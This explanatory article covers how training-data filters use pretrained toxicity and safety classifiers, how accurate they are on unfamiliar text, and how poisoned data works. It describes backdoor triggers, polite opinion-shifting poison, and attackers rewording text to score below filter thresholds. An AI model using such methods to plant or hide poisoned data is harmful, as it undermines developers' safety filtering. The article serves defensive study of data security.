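# How training-data filters depend on pretrained classifiers, and how well they withstand poisoned data

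## What are data filters, pretrained classifiers and poisoned data?

Language models learn mostly from text that comes from sources their developers do not control, such as crawls of the public web, forum archives and conversations that strangers upload to sharing sites. Some of this text is abusive, dangerous or false. A data filter scores each example before training and removes, rewrites, relabels or down-weights the ones that score badly. Because no team could read billions of documents, software does the scoring. This software is often a pretrained classifier, a model that someone has already trained to label text and that the developer reuses on a dataset the classifier's makers never saw. Poisoned data consists of training examples that someone has deliberately placed or altered so that the finished model behaves in a way its developer does not want.

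A filter can screen the data for each stage of training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines pretraining as the stage in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data. Fine-tuning then adapts that model to a particular task or domain. The "pretrained" in "pretrained classifier" refers to the classifier's own training, and such a classifier can screen data for either stage. For a filter, the stages differ mostly in the volume of data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained the fairly small models in *Deep Ignorance* on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A company that fine-tunes a customer-service chatbot may have a few thousand conversations, so it can run a slow detector on every one.

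### One document through a filter

Suppose the document is a web page on hygiene in hospital laboratories, with text x. The detector gives x a score s(x) between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the text looks more like bad text. The developer chooses a threshold t beforehand. If s(x) is below t, the page goes into the training set. Otherwise the filter acts on it.

O'Brien and colleagues designed a two-stage filter to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of their models. The first stage passes any document with fewer than two terms from a word list, which was 91.58% of their pretraining documents. The hygiene page might not pass, since "pathogen" is on the list. A classifier then scores the full text of each document the list caught, and it would probably give the hygiene page a low score, which would return the page to the training set. On the data for the final phase of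 training, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the full filter removed 4.96%, because the classifier scored nearly half of the documents the list caught as harmless.

The developer chooses the threshold. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tried a range of thresholds for a filter against information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and selected 0.939. If the threshold is too low, the filter also removes ordinary chemistry and biology from the training data. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), a defence for chatbots fine-tuned on untrusted conversations, uses a threshold of 0.5. This lower threshold doesn't necessarily make its filter stricter, because two classifiers can give the same page very different scores. Filters also differ in the form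 of their output. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters and three guard models over the same web sentences. Two of the filters were word lists that returned only yes or no. The other two returned continuous scores, and the researchers had to clip one set of scores to fit between 0 and 1.

Removing flagged text is the simplest option, but there are others. *Safety Pretraining*, a framework for building safety into a model from the start, rewrites unsafe web text into safer narratives. Cheruvu and colleagues keep the user's side of a flagged conversation and replace the reply with a harmless synthetic one. A developer can also train on bad text with a special tag in front of it, so that the model learns to distinguish it from other text. Chen and colleagues object that a model trained this way still acquires the harmful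 knowledge, and that a user may be able to extract it with a clever enough prompt.

### The detectors, from cheap to expensive

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the filtering strategies into eight categories, including word lists and toxicity classifiers. Word lists take almost no compute to run. A typical list flags any sentence that contains one of its terms, whatever the rest of the sentence is about.

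The next type of filter is a small classifier based on word statistics, usually built with fastText. It learns a numerical representation for each word or short run of words and combines them into one score. Word order beyond neighbouring words has little effect, so a denial at the start of a long sentence barely changes the score of an offensive phrase at the end. According to Chen and colleagues, these classifiers need orders of magnitude less compute than even a small language model.

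BERT-type classifiers are named after a 2018 Google model that represents each word based on the words around it. They can sometimes distinguish a slur from a quotation of one. HateBERT, one of the filters in the 2026 audit, is BERT further trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. O'Brien and colleagues built their own classifier by training ModernBERT, a newer relative, on 198,184 labelled documents. It needed an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the language model, partly because the word list greatly reduces the amount of text it has to process.

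Commercial moderation services, such as Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, run on the provider's machines. The developer sends text over the internet and gets scores back. These services' place in this order is approximate because it depends on price and rate limits.

Guard models are language models fine-tuned to give safety verdicts. *Opir* (2026) traces the approach to Llama Guard, which Meta made from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Llama Guard's prompt contains a written policy with six categories of harm, and the model answers "safe" or "unsafe". *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, covers guard models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Smaller BERT-type safety classifiers need less compute, but *Opir* reports that they have lower coverage and accuracy.

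The most expensive option is to ask a large general-purpose model. Cheruvu and colleagues found a neat way to get a score out of one. They show a safety-trained chat model a conversation and ask whether it is safe to write the next turn, yes or no. The model assigns each answer a log-likelihood, ℓ(yes) and ℓ(no), and a standard formula turns the pair into a probability:

P(no) = exp(ℓ(no)) / [exp(ℓ(yes)) + exp(ℓ(no))]

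If P(no) is 0.5 or more, the conversation counts as toxic. This method needs no labelled examples or training, but a large model has to process every conversation.

These differences in compute explain why developers chain detectors. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-language model, orders its filters so that the early steps remove as much text as possible before the later ones run. A small enough dataset can justify a larger, slower classifier. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness and safety called the Columbia Convening, suggests using a small guard model in the live product and a larger, slower one to clean data offline, where no user is waiting. The two should differ because a classifier that missed some content in the product will miss the same content in the training data.

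### What the scores measure

A toxicity classifier scores how rude, abusive or hateful a text is. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) quotes a common definition of toxicity, which concerns behaviour in conversation: "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". A safety classifier scores text against a list of harmful categories, which may include violent crime, self-harm or weapons. A sentiment classifier scores how positive or negative a text is, whether the text is a film review or something dangerous.

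Sentiment, toxicity and safety classifiers can disagree about the same sentence. "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us" is negative, but neither toxic nor unsafe. A cheerful, polite guide to forging a prescription is unsafe despite its tone. An affectionate insult between friends may well score as toxic.

Safety classifiers also use different lists of harms, so a developer who swaps one for another changes the definition of harm, perhaps without meaning to. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, uses 12 hazard categories from the industry consortium MLCommons. The version of Llama Guard in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues has 14, the academic model MD-Judge has 66, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. On 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, more than two thirds of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts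 concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three quarters of MD-Judge's fell under representation and toxicity.

### Counting the mistakes

Take an invented set of 10,000 documents, of which 100 are bad, and a detector that produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad documents | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good documents | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

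Recall is the share of bad documents that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are bad, here 80 out of 278, or about 29%. The false positive rate is the share of good documents that the detector flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. A higher threshold means fewer false positives and usually lower recall.

About seven in ten of the flagged documents are good, even though the false positive rate is only 2%, because good documents outnumber bad ones 99 to 1. On a test set of 100 bad and 100 good documents, the same detector would flag 80 of the bad ones and 2 of the good ones, for a precision of 98%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean and reaches 1 for a perfect detector. Here F1 is 0.88 on the balanced test and 0.42 on the realistic mix. A published score therefore means little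 unless the reader knows what share of the test documents were bad.

Chen and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.96 for a large prompted model and 0.94 for a small fine-tuned one, on documents they had generated for the test. They could not afford to run the large model over the whole pretraining corpus, so they used the small one.

### Three kinds of poison, and bad data without a poisoner

The crudest form of poisoned data is openly harmful text. For example, an attacker might add conversations to a railway company's chatbot data in which the assistant answers a question about departure times with "Work it out yourself, you fool." A chatbot trained on enough of these will insult passengers. Cheruvu and colleagues list several ways to get poisoned data into a training set. The attacker can upload a dataset to a public repository, post in forums that developers scrape, supply the data as a contractor,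 or pose as an ordinary user of a chatbot that keeps learning from its conversations.

A backdoor is an unwanted behaviour that a model learns from poisoned text and shows only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose that in a few hundred training examples the question includes the phrase "seven teapots" and the answer is "quack". The trained model answers normally unless the question contains that phrase. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) use a trigger function T to represent the change to the input and a second function L to represent the change to the desired output, so a clean training pair (x, y) becomes (T(x), L(y)). Early attacks inserted a meaningless string such as "cf"; later ones have used a sentence structure as the trigger. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the behaviour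 appears only under very specific conditions, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out.

Poison can also consist of ordinary-looking text that shifts opinions or facts. For example, an attacker might contribute helpful, well-written travel advice that always praises one brand of tea or gives the wrong opening year for a bridge. Such text need not contain a trigger, and nothing in it is rude. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack of this type by Shu and colleagues, who added training examples that mentioned chosen content. The trained models then mentioned that content when used. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, treats the deliberate insertion of inaccurate information as a form of poisoning. Its proposed remedies include fact-checking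 and tracing where data came from, which differ from scoring text for abuse.

The kinds overlap. A backdoor can release insults, for example, or a false claim about a bridge.

Training data can also be poisoned without an attacker. Forums such as Reddit contain toxic conversations, and a developer who collects training data there will collect some of them. Cheruvu and colleagues call this incidental poisoning. A classifier gives the same insult the same score regardless of who wrote it or why. But an attacker can reword a text until it scores below the filter's threshold, which people arguing on a forum have no reason to do.

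### Content and effect

The score s(x) depends on the text x and nothing else. Whether x is poison depends on what happens to a model that trains on it. Write M(D) for the model that results from training on a dataset D, and B for some measure of the unwanted behaviour, such as how often a chatbot insults people. Then the contribution of x is

B(M(D)) − B(M(D without x))

This quantity depends on the other examples in D, the model and the training method, none of which affect s(x). It can also be close to zero for each poisoned example alone but large for a thousand of them together.

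NIST describes an early defence by Nelson and colleagues that judges examples by their effect, dropping any that make the trained model less accurate. This means retraining the model to test each example, which is practical for a small spam filter but not for a model that takes 550 billion tokens to train, so developers judge the text itself instead. That works tolerably for openly harmful poison, because examples that teach abuse also look abusive. But the advice that mentions tea is polite and safe, so a classifier that scores it correctly would still let it through.

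Conversely, text that scores badly, such as a court transcript full of slurs, may still improve a model trained on it. Wang and colleagues cite work by Longpre and others in which toxicity filtering made models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at recognising it.

Human reviewers can also miss poisoned data. *AI Data Security* warns of subtle edits that "appear valid to human reviewers but impact machine understanding". Classifiers usually learn from labels that such reviewers supply, so if the reviewers see nothing wrong with a text, a classifier will not learn from their labels to flag it.

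## Where do training pipelines rely on these classifiers?

OpenAI screens the training data for its main models with classifiers, but it says little publicly about them. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company used its own Moderation API and unnamed "safety classifiers". The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has almost the same sentence but omits the Moderation API. It also changes the stated aim from helping to "prevent" the use of harmful content to helping "prevent or reduce" it. OpenAI may have replaced the Moderation API or just stopped mentioning it.

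The newest account is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires. Under illegal content, it says that OpenAI's measures "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash-matching and model-based classifiers. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so it only finds copies. Keyword rules only find listed words, so the classifiers have to judge new text that contains none of them. There is a lot of such text, because the model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. Its sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) and, depending on users' settings, ChatGPT conversations, and strangers can add text to both.

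Anthropic gives even less detail. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions filtering methods "including deduplication and classification". For Claude Opus 5, the box on illegal content in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) contains one sentence, about "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Google's older reports were similar. Stranisci and Hardmeier quote the 2023 Gemini report, which says Google filters harmful content "based on our policies", and the 2024 Gemma report, which mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers". They found no description of harm filtering for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Specialists also disagree about which tool DeepMind used in training Gopher. Stranisci and Hardmeier list Perspective, while *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) says the developers used Google SafeSearch.

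In October 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot published a model's scores on a hacking test with and without the removal of cyberattack material from its training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed this material before releasing the model's weights, the learned parameters that anyone can download and modify. The score fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Most of the gain in hacking ability therefore remained after the removal. It probably came from practice at ordinary coding, which a filter for attack material isn't meant to flag. Maier (2026) cautions in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement is a launch post and not a technical report.

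Regulation hasn't filled the gaps so far. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the EU form includes details about the removal of illegal content, but a developer can answer with a sentence like Anthropic's. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin have scored 80 of these forms and, in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, criticize vague and incomplete answers. The commentary *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* faults California's disclosure law, AB 2013, for not requiring developers to disclose which steps they take to filter dangerous material. For the largest models, then, outsiders don't know who labelled the classifier's training data, where the developer set the threshold, how much text the filter removed or how often it was wrong.

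### Open pipelines, step by step

Developers of open datasets do publish their filtering methods. In August 2023 the Allen Institute for AI released Dolma, an English corpus of three trillion tokens, together with its filtering code. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes version 1.6, whose web portion started from 25 snapshots of Common Crawl. One fastText classifier kept the pages that looked like English. Simple rules then removed boilerplate, such as paragraphs that do not end in punctuation. Two more fastText classifiers scored every remaining sentence, one for "hate" and one for "NSFW" (sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work). The team had trained both on Jigsaw Toxic Comments, a set of human-labeled comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that Jigsaw, a Google unit, released in 2017. The filter deleted any sentence that scored above the threshold and kept the rest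 of the page.

The Dolma team tried two thresholds for its toxicity filters. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the content, and 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9%. Scores clustered near 0 and 1, so the lower threshold removed anything with even a slight hint of toxicity. The team trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on each version, and the stricter filter generally gave better results on ordinary benchmarks. The team still chose 0.4, because its filters for quality, toxicity and duplicates overlapped so little that the stricter setting would have left it short of its token target. The amount of toxic text in Dolma therefore depends partly on how many web pages the team had downloaded.

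A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments is poorly suited to old books. Arnett and colleagues worked with Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text, much of it from the 18th and 19th centuries and full of scanning errors. An existing toxicity classifier gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and was sensitive to words like "fear" and "army". Word lists were no better, since one newspaper collection used "bitch" only for dogs and other animals. They therefore built their own classifier, Celadon. They labelled a few passages by hand, used these to refine a prompt for Meta's Llama 3.1, and had Llama label two million samples. They then trained a small BERT-type model on about 640,000 of them. Celadon can label 100,000 samples in five minutes on one processor, compared with 205 minutes for Llama.

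Celadon gives each text a score from 0 to 3 for each of five categories: race and origin, gender, religion, ability and violence. The pipeline adds these up:

- If the total is 3 or less and no category reaches 3, the text stays as it is.
- If the total is 4 to 6, or a single category supplies a total of 3, Llama writes a content warning to go with the text.
- If the total is 7 or more, the text goes back to Llama for closer scrutiny, and Llama rewrites the worst cases.

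A sermon that scores 3 for religion and 2 for violence would get a warning. If it also scored 2 for gender, its total would be 7. The researchers set these thresholds leniently because public-domain text is scarce. They also knew that both Llama and Celadon could be oversensitive. Celadon's accuracy, corrected for the rarity of high scores, was 70% to 75%, depending on the category.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) criticised existing filters for a different reason, arguing that the filters confuse discussing a harm with promoting it. HarmFormer, the classifier they built at Microsoft, labels each web page as safe, topical or toxic for each of five types of harm. A clinical page on preventing suicide is topical, while a page that romanticises suicide is toxic, so a filter can keep the first and drop the second. The researchers used a detailed prompt to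 have OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni label three million web pages, then trained the classifier, a BERT-type model for long documents, on about 253,000 of them.

HarmFormer reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81 on toxic pages. However, GPT-4 Omni had labelled the test pages too, so these figures measure how closely HarmFormer matches the labels GPT-4 Omni gave with its prompt. On 491 pages labelled by two human experts, GPT-4 Omni with that prompt had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. HarmFormer's recall also varied widely by type of harm, at 0.88 for sexual content but only 0.44 for hate and violence. The prompt worked far worse with other models, and recall fell to 0.03 with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1.

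GigaVerbo-v2, a Portuguese corpus described in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), is a more recent example. Its developers trained their own classifiers and published an educational-quality score and a toxicity score for every document. They excluded documents with a toxicity score above 3 from pretraining, but released them as a separate subset for researchers who study toxicity. That subset is under 1% of the corpus by size. Because the scores are public, others can choose a different threshold.

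These examples concern pretraining, but tools for smaller post-training datasets depend on classifiers too. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit that uses Detoxify, a free third-party toxicity classifier that scores text on six dimensions. The toolkit filters text by the highest of the six scores. In the example settings, it accepts anything below 0.1 and rejects anything above 0.5, and a language model can judge the cases in between. This saves a lot of computation, but poisoned text that scores 0.05 is accepted without reaching the more capable language model.

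### Two filters for weapons knowledge

Because toxicity classifiers miss text that is polite but dangerous, some developers build filters for one dangerous subject. Chen and colleagues compared six methods for finding the weapons information they wanted to remove, some of them variants of one another. They fine-tuned a small language model on labelled documents and prompted a much larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a written policy. They also trained a fastText classifier and compiled a list of dangerous names to count in each document. Another method, "holdout loss", uses a model trained on harmful documents and flags any text that this model predicts much better than an ordinary model does.

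The prompted Claude model had the highest F1 score on the synthetic test documents but did badly on the real task. When Chen and colleagues used it as a second step after the small fine-tuned classifier, the models they trained on the filtered data became slightly better at weapons questions. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that a short written policy is a poor substitute for labelled examples. Adding the list of names to the fine-tuned classifier did not consistently help either, so they used the small classifier alone.

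To measure the effect, they trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge relevant to weapons, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. A model that guesses gets 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

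Accuracy on ordinary science questions did not drop significantly. This is encouraging, but the unfiltered model's accuracy was already low, and the difference was about three questions in a hundred. The result doesn't show how much a filter would reduce the accuracy of a model that answers most of these questions correctly.

O'Brien and colleagues got a larger effect, but their classifier contributed less to it than the description of a two-stage filter suggests. Llama 3.3 extracted the terms for the word list from 24,453 biology papers and similar documents in a collection that accompanies WMDP. The "strong" version of the filter used only this list and removed every document it caught. The "weak" version did the same in pretraining and added the ModernBERT classifier only for the final phase. Because the classifier reviewed only documents the list had caught, it could mistakenly let a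 dangerous one back in but could not catch one the list had missed. In this version, the researchers also replaced removed documents with ones that the list had caught but the classifier had approved, so that the models would still see plenty of biology.

Both versions reduced 6.9-billion-parameter models to roughly chance level on sentence-completion questions about biology from WMDP, without noticeably affecting general ability. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biology text meant to restore the knowledge, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. They could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. The word list, the test questions and the text used for further training all came from WMDP and its companion data, so the filter may be less thorough on dangerous biology that WMDP does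 not cover.

### Four uses of a score

The effect of a wrong score depends on what the pipeline does with it. In ordinary training, the model adjusts its parameters to reduce a total error over all examples:

total error = Σ w(x) · error(x)

Here w(x) is the weight of example x, which is normally 1 and is set to 0 when the example is dropped. Dolma drops single sentences, and O'Brien and colleagues drop whole documents.

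Reweighting changes w(x) to some other value, often by repeating documents. The developers of Dolma 3, a successor to Dolma, repeat documents they rate as high quality between two and seven times. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a corpus that starts from Dolma 3 but increases the share of harmful documents. The researchers scored 1.15 trillion tokens from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe) with SafeLM, a safety classifier from the earlier *Safety Pretraining* project. They then built a 500-billion-token training set that includes every document with a score of 3 or more. By their token counts, this raised the share of documents rated harmful from about 2.4% in the original pool to 5.5% in the training set.

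Tagging keeps the text but adds information about it. In the same project, the researchers annotated the documents rated harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. Google's method for PaLM 2 in 2023 was simpler. According to Arnett and colleagues, it used Perspective scores to tag part of the data with control tokens, special markers that indicate how toxic a text is. Celadon's content warnings serve the same purpose in more words. In rewriting, the fourth use, another model's version of x replaces the original in the training data.

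In an audit, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* rescored samples of its flagged documents. Of those first scored 3, 85% received a lower score, as did 98% of those first scored 4. A filter that dropped everything scored 3 or higher would therefore have deleted mostly acceptable text, at least among the documents scored 3. Tagging acceptable text by mistake only adds an unnecessary annotation, while rewriting it loses the original wording.

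All four uses are equally exposed to the opposite mistake, in which a poisoned document gets a low score. The pipeline then doesn't drop, down-weight, tag or rewrite the document, and the model trains on it unchanged. The audit doesn't show how often this happened, because it covered only documents that the classifier had already flagged.

### Shared ancestry

Many of these filters are related, because a few sources supply the labels for a large number of classifiers.

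| Classifier | Where its labels come from |
|---|---|
| Dolma's two filters | Jigsaw comments |
| Detoxify | Jigsaw comments, from several releases |
| profanity-check | Jigsaw comments and a collection of tweets |
| Celadon | Llama 3.1 |
| HarmFormer | GPT-4 Omni |
| O'Brien and colleagues' classifier | Biology experts, plus a language model for general text |

The first three tools all learned from comments that people labelled for Jigsaw. Soldaini and colleagues trained their own models, Detoxify is a neural network that anyone can download, and profanity-check is a small program that, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the makers of the Pile used to filter that dataset in 2020. Jigsaw itself made Perspective, which is closing down. One of the word lists that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested is also connected to profanity-check, because its compilers refined it using the same tweets that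 helped to train that program. Some of these links are looser than others. Detoxify's "unbiased" version, the default in CuratorKIT, learned from a later Jigsaw release with different comments and extra labels for mentions of identity groups.

Newer classifiers mostly get their labels from large language models, which replaces one shared source of labels with another. Errors in these labels can carry over to the classifier, as they did with HarmFormer. The GPT-4 Omni prompt that labeled its training data had trouble with news pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them, and most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages of this type. Any other classifier trained on labels from that prompt would probably have the same weakness.

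This matters to a developer who runs two classifiers for safety. Suppose each misses 20% of abusive documents. If their errors are independent, only 4% of the abuse gets past both. If they learned the same errors from the same labels, close to 20% could get past both, and the second classifier would add little protection. A reader can look up the label source for Dolma and allow for shared errors. OpenAI has not published the label sources for the classifiers behind GPT-6 Astra, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they would make the same mistakes.

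## How accurate are the classifiers on harmful text they were not trained on?

A developer who reuses a classifier usually knows how it scored on its makers' test set, which tends to resemble its training data, but poisoned text may look quite different. Cheruvu and colleagues checked how well existing classifiers detect toxic conversations unlike their training data before building a defence for fine-tuned chatbots.

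The researchers assembled two test sets. The "offensive" one has 12,000 toxic exchanges with insults, threats, profanity and hate speech, taken from Reddit and from sessions in which crowdworkers tried to provoke chatbots. The "specialised" one has 2,200 exchanges whose toxicity is hard to see without the earlier part of the conversation. The reply may agree with a toxic remark, express a biased opinion about a person or group, or ignore signs that the user is at risk, such as hints of self-harm. The researchers paired each set with an equal number of harmless exchanges from PersonaChat, a dataset in which crowdworkers make small talk while playing assigned characters.

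| Classifier | Recall, offensive | False positive rate, offensive | F1, offensive | Recall, specialised | False positive rate, specialised | F1, specialised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perspective | 52.1% | 0.39% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 0.09% | 71.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 55.3% | 0.48% | 71.0% | 64.4% | 0.45% | 78.1% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 81.9% | 2.45% | 88.8% | 83.2% | 2.83% | 89.4% |
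| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 85.8% | 2.05% | 91.2% | 81.3% | 2.11% | 88.5% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | 72.9% | 7.22% | 79.6% | 68.1% | 7.53% | 76.2% |

Averaged over the two sets, F1 was 70% for Perspective and 74.5% for OpenAI's service. The researchers also used LLaMA-2-Chat models as "refusal classifiers" by asking them whether it was safe to write the next turn. The best of these models on each set had an average F1 of 90.3%.

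F1 is a slightly misleading measure here. On a half-toxic test set, a filter that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%, almost the same as Perspective's score on the offensive set. Perspective is far more useful than such a filter because it hardly ever flagged a harmless exchange. Its weakness was low recall, which depends on the threshold the researchers set at 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught more toxic exchanges but produced more false positives, so some of the gap between Perspective and LLaMA-2-Chat may come from the choice of threshold. The false positive rates are also low partly because PersonaChat's small talk about pets is easy to recognise as harmless. The web has many court reports and medical pages that are harder to recognise as harmless.

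The averages also combine very different detection rates within the specialised set. OpenAI's service caught 83.7% of the biased opinions and 69.5% of the replies that agreed with toxic remarks, but only 36.5% of the replies that ignored a risk. Perspective's rates for the same three categories were 50.5%, 84.0% and 19.7%. A developer who switched from Perspective to OpenAI's service would catch more biased opinions but miss more replies that agree with toxic remarks.

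The refusal classifier relies on safety training that Meta had already given LLaMA-2-Chat. The same question worked poorly with models that lacked such training. Google's FLAN-T5 had an F1 below 50% on both sets, and OPT-IML, an older Meta model, flagged about 63% of the harmless exchanges. Results also depended on the prompt's wording. The researchers averaged results over ten versions of the prompt, and the recall of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points across them, so a developer with only one version could easily have picked a bad one.

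Conventional training on labelled data did not transfer well either. Cheruvu and colleagues tested a filter that He and colleagues had made by adapting a small language model, T5, to one labelled dataset. They chose the version that had transferred best to other datasets in He's tests. Its F1 was 48.9% on the offensive set and 60.2% on the specialised set, both below the 66.7% from flagging everything.

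### Newer guard models

These results are partly outdated, because LLaMA-2-Chat is from 2023 and the researchers used a version of OpenAI's service that did not yet return probabilities. The problem persists in more recent tests, at least for small guard models.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested guard models and general-purpose models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven public safety datasets. Half of the items were harmful. Among the guard models, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's written policy covers only four types of harm, so it missed most of the harmful items in a dataset that covers 14. Among the general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was more balanced, missing 19.4% of the harmful items and flagging 9.7%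 of the harmless ones.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a larger comparison of 14 open models on 79,331 prompts, found an even wider range of recall, from 15.8% to 84.0%. However, nearly three quarters of the "unsafe" prompts, and all of the "safe" ones, were labelled using Perspective scores. On those prompts, a guard model whose result differed from Perspective's was counted as wrong, even though Perspective missed about half of the toxic exchanges in the Optimus test. The five best guard models had a recall of 86% to 95% on the prompts that people labelled, compared with 62% to 80% on the Perspective-labelled ones. So some of the apparent misses are probably differences in what counts as unsafe. For example, the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 81% of the violent prompts but only 12% of the profane ones, which makes sense for a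 model built to detect hazards more than rudeness.

Guard models do especially badly when the format of the text changes. Two recent guard-model projects, *StepGuard* and *UniGuard*, tested existing guards on AI agent logs, which record a model's actions and the results its tools return. In *StepGuard* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an average F1 of 19.1% on complete logs and Llama Guard 3 had 15.7%, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.4. This matters for screening agent logs before training on them.

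Classifiers of the same size can differ in how well they handle unfamiliar text. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters that beat a Qwen3Guard of the same size by an average of 45 F1 points on formats and policies that were new to it. It had been trained on more varied ways of presenting a safety decision. A 4-billion-parameter guard with narrower training, specialised in checking written policies, did well on that task but failed on agent logs.

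Large reasoning models are also unreliable at some moderation tasks. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the company's own figures for "multi-policy accuracy", a test that involves several written policies. Its internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger open safeguard model 46.3% and GPT-5 Thinking 43.2%. These figures can't be compared with accuracy on a single yes-or-no question, but they suggest that a capable model can misjudge content even when it is given the right policies.

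### Why accuracy drops

The most common cause of errors is a mismatch between what labellers were asked to mark and what the developer wants to remove. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Perspective's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude or unreasonable and likely to drive people away, but the instructions let labellers mark a comment that met either condition. Researchers then used the scores to study hate speech and political incivility, which differ from toxicity under either definition. In one study the review cites, Perspective's F1 was at most 0.33 at any threshold when compared with human labels of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress.

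Even an accurate definition may be too strict or too lenient for a new task. *FlexGuard* (2026) criticises most moderation models for giving only a safe-or-unsafe verdict, which adapts poorly when a platform changes how strict it is. Harsh and colleagues raised the threshold for "unsafe" in their answer key from a Perspective score of 0.3 to 0.7 and left the guard models' verdicts unchanged. The measured precision of Alibaba's Qwen Guard fell from 97% to 34%.

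Sentiment classifiers have a similar problem when the subject changes. "Unpredictable" is praise for a thriller's plot but a complaint about a car's brakes, so a classifier trained on film reviews can misclassify a car review.

Missing context probably explains many of the failures on the specialised set. Suppose a user writes that she has stopped eating and doesn't care what happens to her, and the chatbot replies, "Sounds like a relaxing week!" The reply is harmful only because of the message it answers. Perspective's designers built it to score isolated sentences or short texts. Hartmann and colleagues report that it systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers need background knowledge to recognise. Perspective also mislabels replies that argue against hate.

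Classifiers can also miss harmful text in long documents. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, around 80 words of English, and its published documentation did not mention this limit. If a developer submitted a 1,000-word page in one piece, an abusive paragraph at the end would not affect the score. Splitting the page into sentences, as Dolma's filters do, gets every part scored but removes context.

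Both Hu and Harsh and colleagues tested only English, so the main comparisons don't measure errors in other languages. *Baszta* (2026) presents a safety classifier for Polish. Of the versions trained, the one that scored best on familiar data did worst on unfamiliar data, which shows how hard it can be to choose a model for new text. Adjusting the training settings changed the score on unfamiliar data by only 0.4 percentage points, while adding synthetic text about crime, written in a matching style, improved detection of that category by about 40 points. The developers also wanted synthetic examples about self-harm, but Microsoft's Azure content filter blocked most of their requests. *BabelSafe* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its guard model, trained on multilingual examples built around written policies, also did well on six other safety benchmarks.

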